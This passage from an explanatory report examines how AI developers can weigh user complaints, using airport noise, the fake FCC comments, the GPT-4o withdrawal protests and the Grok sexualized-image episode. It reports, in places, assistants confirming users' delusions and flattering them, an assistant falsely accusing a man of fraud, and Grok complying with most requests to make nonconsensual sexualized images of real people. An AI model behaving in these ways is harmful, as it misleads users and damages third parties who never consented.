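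San Francisco's airport registered 890,376 complaints that year from 9,561 callers, or about 93 each. These complaints are harder to dismiss because more than 9,000 people made them, but the total still exaggerates how widespread the annoyance was. Protests about AI can follow the same pattern to a lesser degree. In one sample of the #Keep4o campaign against the withdrawal of GPT-4o, 381 accounts wrote 1,482 posts, or about four each.

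Dourado and Russell worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, and worried that a small minority was pushing regulators toward noise limits that were too strict. Their evidence that this minority influenced regulators is weaker than their evidence that complaints were concentrated among a few people. They had no data on complaints sent directly to the federal aviation regulator, and they call the steady tightening of noise standards circumstantial evidence that complaining works.

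The concentration also doesn't prove that the noise was harmless. *Perception vs. Reality* (2021), a study of airport noise, cites earlier research in which further complaints became more likely as noise increased, though economic and social factors mattered too. So complaints carry some information about noise. A nineteenth call in one day from the same house adds very little information, but the house may still be unbearably loud. An AI developer could reasonably count a user who complains often only once when estimating how common a problem is, and still look into that user's complaint as carefully as any other.

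### Fake complaints

Counting people instead of messages works only if the people are real. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that a state investigation found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

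An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. According to internal documents, the campaign was supposed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules, and investigators couldn't identify who had sent at least 1.6 million others on that side.

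The industry campaign hired six companies to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The companies instead made up responses and attached the names of real consumers without their consent. One used information stolen in a data breach. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

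Removing comments with repeated names would not have been enough here, because millions of the names belonged to different, real people. The student used made-up names and automated software. Since then, language models have made it easy to word every comment differently, so checks for repeated text are weaker too. But AI-written text alone is poor evidence of fraud, because someone with a real grievance may use an assistant to write it down.

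The attorney general recommended technical barriers to unauthorized bulk submissions, and proof that people had agreed to comments sent in their names. An AI developer could more easily accept complaints only from logged-in accounts and check whether each account received the answer in question. That would stop many fakes, but it could also shut out the man the assistant wrongly linked to a fraud, who may have no account. To assess his complaint, the developer would have to check the accusation instead of his account history.

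Organized complaints can also be genuine. If 10,000 people knowingly sign the same letter, all 10,000 were willing to sign it, but they have made only one argument. This distinction matters less under the rules for US agencies. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that an agency may not base a rule on how many comments support or oppose it. The agency has to rely on the facts and arguments in the record and respond to the major criticisms. Formally, then, sending a million copies of a comment should achieve no more than sending one. The broadband campaign's spending suggests that its organizers thought numbers would matter anyway.

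### Who rates an assistant's answers

Few people rate assistants, and those who do are unusual. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Google's coding assistant Cider Chat gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Users also react in the conversation itself, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in two collections of real chats, positive reactions were rare and later messages often contained negative ones.

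How much feedback users give also depends on the product's design. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to giving feedback, including the difficulty of checking an assistant's answers and explaining what is wrong with them. An experimental interface designed to lower these barriers drew more feedback than ordinary ChatGPT, and the feedback was more specific. A developer that made a similar improvement might receive more complaints even if its assistant stayed the same.

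In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used a simulation to show how misleading raw ratings can be. Simulated users rated answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of which counted as good. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Reweighting the ratings so that each topic counted in proportion to its real share of conversations raised the estimate to between 36% and 38%, still far below 62%.

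The numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down don't show how many answers were good unless we also know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Suppose 1,000 conversations about some topic produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Perhaps 500 of the answers were good, and 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users clicked. Or perhaps 800 were good, and the rates were 1.25% and 15%. Both explanations fit the clicks exactly, and even with more sophisticated statistics, we can't tell which is right without some outside knowledge.

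Morandi and Viswanathan supplied that knowledge as a rough assumption about how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. The estimate rose to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72% that included the right answer. When dissatisfied simulated users were no more likely to click than satisfied ones, the same assumption made the corrected estimate off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the raw ratings.

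The claim that companies can get the necessary facts from their own feedback channels seems too optimistic. A channel shows how many thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, three to one in the example above, but dissatisfied users could be three times or twelve times as likely to click as satisfied ones. To find out which, someone has to look at unrated conversations.

### Checking complaints against a sample

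The best check is to grade a random sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained about them. A conversation with someone who never complains is then as likely to be graded as one with someone who complains daily.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical tasks, and a stronger model graded the rest on how far they could mislead the user or take over the user's decisions. In 0.076% of conversations, the risk of distorting the user's picture of reality was severe, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, 100 million daily conversations would include about 76,000 such cases.

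Complaints would have been a bad guide to these cases. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. The team also found users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. In the formula, the share of these people who would report harm is close to zero, so the number of complaints can't show how many of them there are.

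Feedback data can also mislead about trends. Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues saw risky ones become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't say whether Claude had changed, because different kinds of people might have started leaving feedback. Repeating the random sample every few months would rule out that explanation, but a change in users' behavior could still account for a trend.

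Sampling also has problems. In this study, Claude models graded Claude's conversations. The stronger model was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and the small model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Each transcript also ends when the user leaves, so the study would usually miss regret that came a week later. The study describes its count of people who were actually misled as a likely minimum.

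Rare harms are particularly hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 99 correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so someone would have to check the flagged messages before reporting a number. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

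Finding no cases of a rare harm in a random sample doesn't rule it out. If 10,000 random conversations contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% limit is 3 divided by the sample size). On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would allow 30,000 cases daily. To find something rarer, a developer has to take a much larger sample, or search the conversations where the harm is most likely and then adjust for that selection.

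Only the developer can sample private conversations, and doing so raises privacy questions even when software hides the details from staff. Outsiders can sample answers that are public, as researchers did to estimate how many sexualized images Grok had posted on X.

Surveys can reveal harm that doesn't appear in transcripts. Suppose the developer asks 2,000 random members of group B whether a wrong deadline cost them money. About 100 would say yes, a rate of 5%, plus or minus one percentage point, which implies that 4,000 to 6,000 people were harmed. With 25 complaints, the reporting rate is then roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. But people can't report a mistake they never noticed, and those who ignore complaint forms may ignore surveys too. A survey of users also leaves out third parties.

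Once a developer has estimated the reporting rate, it can divide later complaints by that rate. Each complaint from group B then stands for 200 people harmed, and each one from group A for 20. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it multiplies errors. Ten fake complaints from people claiming to belong to group B would raise the estimate by 2,000. The rate can also change suddenly if a newspaper covers the problem or the developer moves the report button. Having staff examine more of group B's conversations is probably safer than changing the assistant based on the multiplied number. New York's parks department was considering a similar approach, with extra inspections in neighborhoods that report less.

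### What a single complaint can prove

All these methods estimate how common a problem is. A single complaint is almost no evidence of that, but it can prove that something happened. In one complaint in the FTC's database, a user said that ChatGPT mentioned their name and school after they had deleted everything it remembered and the settings page showed no saved memories. FedScoop could not verify the story, but if OpenAI's records confirmed it, that one case would disprove any claim that deletion always works, however many other users were satisfied.

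The developer may have trouble reproducing the fault, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant makes a false accusation in one answer out of 50, a tester who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. "We could not reproduce this" is therefore a weak reply to someone with a saved conversation, unless the developer also says how many times it tried and whether it used the same version of the model.

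A complaint can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody was testing for. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a model revise answers either with the user's comment or from the conversation alone, and argues that users notice things that models don't. This matters for the sampling described above because an AI grader can count only the failures it recognizes. After one person describes a new failure, the developer can add it to the grader's instructions and search a random sample for more cases.

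In US rulemaking, a single submission can have similar power, even if no one else makes the same point. According to the Office of the Federal Register, persuasive new data or a difficult criticism in the record can lead an agency to change a proposed rule or abandon it.

The man the assistant wrongly linked to a fraud would have a claim even if it had slandered nobody else. The number of other victims affects whether the developer should retrain the model or only block one answer.

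## Paying users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Whether an accurate complaint changes anything depends heavily on what the people complaining can do if the developer ignores them. Paying customers can at least stop paying, which the economist Albert O. Hirschman called exit. They can instead stay and press the company to change its product, for instance by writing to it or protesting in public, which he called voice.

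Hirschman's idea came from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly but faced little demand for reform. Lowenstein (2025) explains that the most disgruntled freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways lost their complaints along with their business. Easy exit therefore weakens voice, but voice also needs some possibility of exit, because a company has little reason to listen to customers who could never leave. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treats leaving as generally requiring no sacrifice, except from loyal customers, while complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money.

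Subscribers who want a particular ChatGPT model can't buy it from another company, so cancelling costs OpenAI money but doesn't get them the model. People who preferred GPT-4o were in this position when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 and again in February 2026. They protested both times, but OpenAI restored the model only the first time.

### From removal to retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the new model. GPT-4o remained available only through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

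The next day, Altman took questions on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, the most common theme was the loss of GPT-4o, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Altman soon promised to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by August 12 it was available on all paid plans, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* linked the reversal to people leaving, so cancellations may have made the protest more effective, though Altman publicly credited users' feedback and passion.

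Altman also promised that if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again, it would give "plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was more specific in an interview, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He said OpenAI would warn users in advance, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans."

In September, subscribers learned that ChatGPT might not answer with GPT-4o even when they had selected it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces this change to a router that OpenAI announced on September 2 and Turley confirmed on September 27. The router could switch models partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The company had a safety reason for the router, but people who valued GPT-4o mainly for emotional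 conversations could now lose it during those conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had restored the model partly to give subscribers more time to move their work. It added that its newer models now had adjustable warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

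The protest that followed was larger than the one in August. Wu's count of #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the planned date.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had begun to build their own versions through the API. These could only partly replace what they were losing, because on February 17 OpenAI also removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024, so it lacked the changes made in later updates.

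### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

OpenAI's figure covers all ChatGPT users. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could open the menu for selecting a model. Most of the people in the figure could not have chosen GPT-4o even if they had wanted to. A fairer measure would count only people who had access:

share among people with access = 0.1% / share of users who had access

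If 5% of users had access to GPT-4o, 2% of those users chose it on a given day. That share would be 1% if 10% had access, and 4% if 2.5% did. OpenAI's announcement does not include the percentage of users who had access, so the correct figure can't be calculated from it.

The number of people represented by the 0.1% figure is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that it could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI instead meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number was closer to 800,000. Both estimates leave out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week, perhaps for one kind of work.

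Few people change a default setting, so low use is also weak evidence of low value. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Altman on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus users and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. After the release of GPT-5, which can switch to reasoning automatically, the shares rose to 24% and 7%. Many people had apparently benefited too little from a better option because they had to select it themselves.

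OpenAI said that usage would decide GPT-4o's future, but it controlled many of the conditions that affected usage. It had put the model behind a subscription, made another model the default, and sent some of the most personal conversations to other models.

None of this suggests that most subscribers wanted GPT-4o. Even if 4% chose it daily, the rest did not, and after months of publicity many of them must have known it was available. The figure supports OpenAI's statement that most usage had moved to newer models, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining GPT-4o users would lose.

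### What the protesters asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first protest. Two researchers read the sample of #keep4o posts mentioned earlier, which contained 1,482 English-language posts published on X by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both.

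Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to use language about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of these posts, 27.7% did, compared with 14.9% of the others. They were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship.

The strongest result comes from very few posts. Only 31 used coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed," and 16 of them (51.6%) also invoked rights. In another 41, users said plainly that OpenAI had removed a choice but used milder words. Of those, 6 (14.6%) invoked rights, about the same share as in the rest of the sample. Lai treats this difference as suggestive, but elsewhere concludes that the forced removal was a key reason individual grievances became a collective protest.

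That conclusion is plausible, but the data can't establish it. All the posts come from a single nine-day episode, and there is no comparison group of users who had received notice or kept the old model. The two categories also overlap in meaning, since someone who complains about losing a choice has almost said that they were entitled to one. And people who post under a protest hashtag may use stronger language because they are writing for an audience.

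Few posts discussed moving to a competitor. Lai's explanation, which fits Hirschman's theory well, is that many users saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another company's assistant could not replace Rui for this user, so only protest could bring him back.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages by 6,270 authors from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Nearly half of the posts with enough text to interpret contained an explicit demand, and many contained more than one.

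| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop rerouting or otherwise altering the model's behavior | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying these users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
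| Provide fair notice, migration time and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Pay compensation or provide other redress | 1% |

The 42% almost certainly understates the wish for continued access. Every post in the collection carried a hashtag that means "keep 4o," but Wu's coding rules did not count a hashtag by itself as a demand. The figures therefore don't show that the protesters wanted accountability more than they wanted the model. The figure for accountability is still informative, because people had to state that demand in their own words.

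Posts also gave varied reasons for keeping the model. Of those that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% cited personalized help with work, study or daily life, or a history of collaboration. People whose income depended on GPT-4o may have had some of the most serious complaints, but they don't seem to have been typical of the campaign.

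Wu had not finished checking the coding when the study appeared. Five AI models and one person had recoded 200 posts to test the categories for reasons, and agreed moderately well. The categories for demands had not been tested this way, so small differences in the table mean little. The users who posted wrote about ten posts each on average, and nothing is known about unhappy users who never posted.

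### Whether the newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, eight about mental health and six in which the user treated the assistant as a companion. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 responses in total. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

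| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing that a user was in danger, but worse at avoiding advice they should have left to a professional. Some of the largest gaps were not visible in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini only 7.64.

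Keeman and Keeman's experiment is too narrow to support their claim that the protesters misdiagnosed what had changed. OpenAI was moving GPT-4o's users to GPT-5.2, which the experiment didn't include. Keeman and Keeman tested the models through the API with a short, neutral prompt, without the memories and long shared history that many users valued. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, so the scale may have been too crude to detect a difference that people noticed in daily use. The empathy score also rewards replies that show an understanding of someone's feelings, but that person can still find the tone of such a reply cold.

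The scoring tool is another weakness. The first author founded the company that makes it, and at the time no one had checked its scores against those of human experts. This affects the safety results too, though small scoring errors are less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one in the self-harm conversation.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a loss because GPT-4o's responses varied more, so people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never attracted a comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman reply that few members of the public ever chatted with o4-mini, which may be right but leaves their explanation untested.

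### Reliance, dependence and cost

The best argument for these users starts with their reliance on the model. OpenAI sold it to them for regular use, and they spent months learning how it behaved and building work around it. One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice "a huge blow." Even if a newer model is better on average, it may break a process that someone had adapted to the old one. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported a written assurance from customer support in June 2025 that no existing model would disappear when GPT-5 came out. That is one person's account, but Altman's promise of plenty of notice was public.

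Notice gives people time to finish projects, save conversations, test replacements and say goodbye, and 15 days is hardly plenty. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users deserve at least several months, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Altman himself had called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI could answer that subscribers had known since August that GPT-4o might not stay, but a warning without a date is little help to someone planning a project.

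Adults may also choose an assistant that scores worse on a benchmark, just as they may choose an old car, and one person's use of GPT-4o doesn't force it on anyone else.

But GPT-4o also raised safety concerns. OpenAI had rolled back its most flattering version in April 2025, and families have since sued over deaths they link to ChatGPT. Platformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the assistant made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Those conversations dated back to May 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so the analysis can't show how much of the problem was specific to that model. Still, a developer with good reason to think a model endangers some users shouldn't have to keep offering it because others like it.

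The users' attachment may be partly a result of the design. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the fault in the design partly explains why the protest was so intense. This argument needs care, because a developer could use it to dismiss almost anyone who likes a product. A person can depend on an assistant and still be right that it helps them. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that socially ostracized or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and compared losing it to losing a support system.

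If a developer helped make users dependent on a model, that is a good reason to withdraw it gradually, but not to keep supplying it forever. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. Some of these could preserve the pattern that made a model harmful, so a developer would have to choose among them case by case.

Keeping old models available also costs money, because they occupy computing hardware and need staff to maintain them. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, GPT-5.1 offered greater capability at a lower or comparable price. OpenAI said that retiring models let it focus on the ones most people use.

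Neither cost nor danger explains why GPT-4o had to leave ChatGPT on February 13 in particular. OpenAI didn't present the retirement as an emergency in its announcement, and it planned to keep versions of the model in the API for another 11 months. API customers pay for each use, and someone distressed is more likely to confide in ChatGPT than in a company's document-sorting software. Those differences could justify withdrawing the model from ChatGPT first, but they don't explain why two weeks' notice was enough. Users had a strong claim to more notice and help with the change, and a much weaker one to permanent access.

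### What payment adds

In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users could have relied on the model just as heavily, and some might have been using the free version because they had little money. If OpenAI restored the model because losing it suddenly harmed people, that reason applied to free users too.

Payment gives users a separate but narrow claim. A subscriber who renewed Plus on January 28 mainly to use GPT-4o had it for 16 of the next 31 days. Refunding the rest would cost about $10. That could be fair to the customer, but it wouldn't meet most of the protesters' demands. Only 1% of the posts with demands asked for compensation or similar redress. The protesters' stronger arguments rested on reliance and on OpenAI's promises, and would have much the same moral force if the product were free.

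A developer can also reasonably reserve expensive extras for paying users. If an old model costs money to run, charging for it is not unfair to free users, provided that everyone gets enough time to adjust. Giving subscribers' complaints more weight than free users' would be much harder to justify for complaints about dangerous advice or false accusations.

The subscribers probably had less leverage than the volume of their complaints suggested. If 100,000 people used GPT-4o daily and each paid $20 a month, their subscriptions were worth $24 million a year. Some would have paid more than $20, but OpenAI would have lost the full amount only if all of them had cancelled, and some would have stayed for the newer models.

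This may help to explain why the smaller protest succeeded. In August, OpenAI had removed several models at once, had no data on how people chose between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and was hearing from professionals as well as people who missed a companion. By January, it had months of usage data and newer models designed partly in response to the complaints. It could more easily measure the risk that users would leave, and that risk was small. Greater concern about safety, among other things, could also explain the difference, and two decisions are too few to distinguish between the explanations. But the number of posts alone doesn't predict what OpenAI did.

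### How business customers fared

In 2026, OpenAI also began withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service from developers who build on its models. Fine-tuning lets a customer train its own version of a model on its own examples, for instance so that the model reliably uses the customer's style or categories. OpenAI notified customers of the wind-down on May 7. Organizations that had never used the service could no longer start. In July, OpenAI also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new versions until January 6, 2027.

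They didn't get the decision reversed, but active customers got eight months to prepare, and their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. This last protection is worth very little to companies that fine-tuned GPT-4o, because OpenAI will shut down the model and its fine-tuned versions in the API on January 14, 2027. A company that wants to train a replacement through the same service has to do so before January 6.

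The notice that OpenAI gave different customers varied widely:

| What they lost | Customers affected | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Free and paying users | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Paying users | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | Paying users | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | Paying users | 90 days |
| GPT-4o in the API, January 2027 | Developers | 92 days |
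| Training new fine-tuned models, January 2027 | Active fine-tuning customers | 244 days |

After the protests, OpenAI gave longer notice for retiring GPT-4.5 and o3, but this is weak evidence that the protests changed its practice. In November 2025, before the second #keep4o protest, the company had already given three months' notice for retiring GPT-5.

Organizations also got more time with GPT-4o itself. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files) until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. These organizations can also turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

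Some of this difference is justified. A hospital or a school may need to retest a system that hundreds of people use, and a failure in a developer's product also affects that developer's customers. But a freelancer can need transition time just as badly. Wu observes that large organizations can protect themselves with contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small organizations usually can't.

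Developers also have a written standard for notice. OpenAI's API policy sets a minimum of six months for generally available models and three months for specialized versions, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Even so, the company gave only three months' notice of GPT-4o's API shutdown on October 14, 2026. Its schedule lists the date but includes no explanation of why the six-month minimum didn't apply. Developers can at least compare that date with a published rule and ask for a reason, whereas ChatGPT subscribers had only Altman's "plenty of notice," which didn't specify a number of days.

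OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its retirement date by paying for dedicated computing capacity, and it invites them to contact its sales team.

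## People harmed by an assistant they do not use

The people who lost GPT-4o knew what had happened to them and could cancel their subscriptions. Third parties often have neither advantage. If an assistant tells a homeowner that a local contractor is under investigation, the contractor may lose the job and never learn why. Only the homeowner can rate the answer, and if the contractor does hear about it, he has no transcript to send.

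The developer also has less reason to listen to him. It can't lose him as a customer, and a correction that helps him may make the product less attractive to paying customers. Developers therefore tend to hear third parties last, often only after someone more powerful has taken up the complaint.

### The Grok images

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through its account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, dates Musk's announcement of the feature to December 24, while the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) puts it around December 29. A stranger could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result.

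Use of Grok rose sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

Women complained under the pictures. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by January 3, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot wrote that post, so it is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had made a decision. Musk had first responded with a laughing emoji, then wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Governments reacted more firmly. India's IT ministry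 gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted the company on January 5.

X's first restriction, on January 9 (January 8 according to the *Times*), limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but the limit did not protect a woman whose harasser was willing to pay. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free.

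Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok around January 11, though Dupré describes this as a ban on X itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation the next day. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

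The order of events suggests that government pressure mattered, but it can't separate that pressure from the public outcry or from a campaign by 28 organizations to have Apple and Google remove Grok from their app stores. No court or regulator had yet ruled against xAI over the images. (Whether a ministry should be able to block an assistant for a whole country is another question.)

The January 14 change mainly covered publicly visible images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website kept producing sexual images in private, where the people depicted were much less likely to find them.

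Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters tested what had changed. Nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), a drop that could be due to chance.

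ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical prompts that Reuters gave them. This weakens the defense xAI offered at a hearing in March. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), the company argued that it couldn't stop all abuse of its tools and shouldn't be penalized for what malicious users did. No developer can prevent every misuse, but complying with two-thirds of such requests is far more than occasional failure.

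### How many images, and how many without consent

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results of a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million sexualized images in total.

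With a sample this large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition of "sexualized" matters more. CCDH counted people in sexual positions, people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, and people coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate set of more than 20,000 images.

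CCDH also found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of 23,338. The estimate is less certain because it depends on few images. Allowing only for sampling error, a reasonable range is about 19,000 to 28,000. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still on X on January 15.

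None of these totals counts victims. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a copy of an *Independent* article, reports CCDH's admission that it had not examined the prompts or the original pictures. CCDH therefore couldn't tell how many images were edits of existing photos, whether those photos were already sexualized, or whether the people in them had consented. The totals would include a swimsuit picture that someone requested of herself, or one of a person who doesn't exist.

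Other evidence suggests that people were often depicted without their consent. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian. That share can't be applied to CCDH's 3 million images, because the two figures measure different things. But even if only one in ten of those images was made without consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

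### What regulators and courts have done since

Ofcom soon found that Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover much of the problem. The Act applies to services where users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that it could investigate how images spread on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened an inquiry into both X and xAI. Three days later it became unlawful in Britain to create such an image or ask for one, which helps against the person typing the prompt.

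Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page updated on October 14, shows that after nine months Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the illegal images and had issued no provisional decision. The page also describes evidence that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, a flaw not directly related to the reports about Grok. The company fixed the flaw immediately, and Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings.

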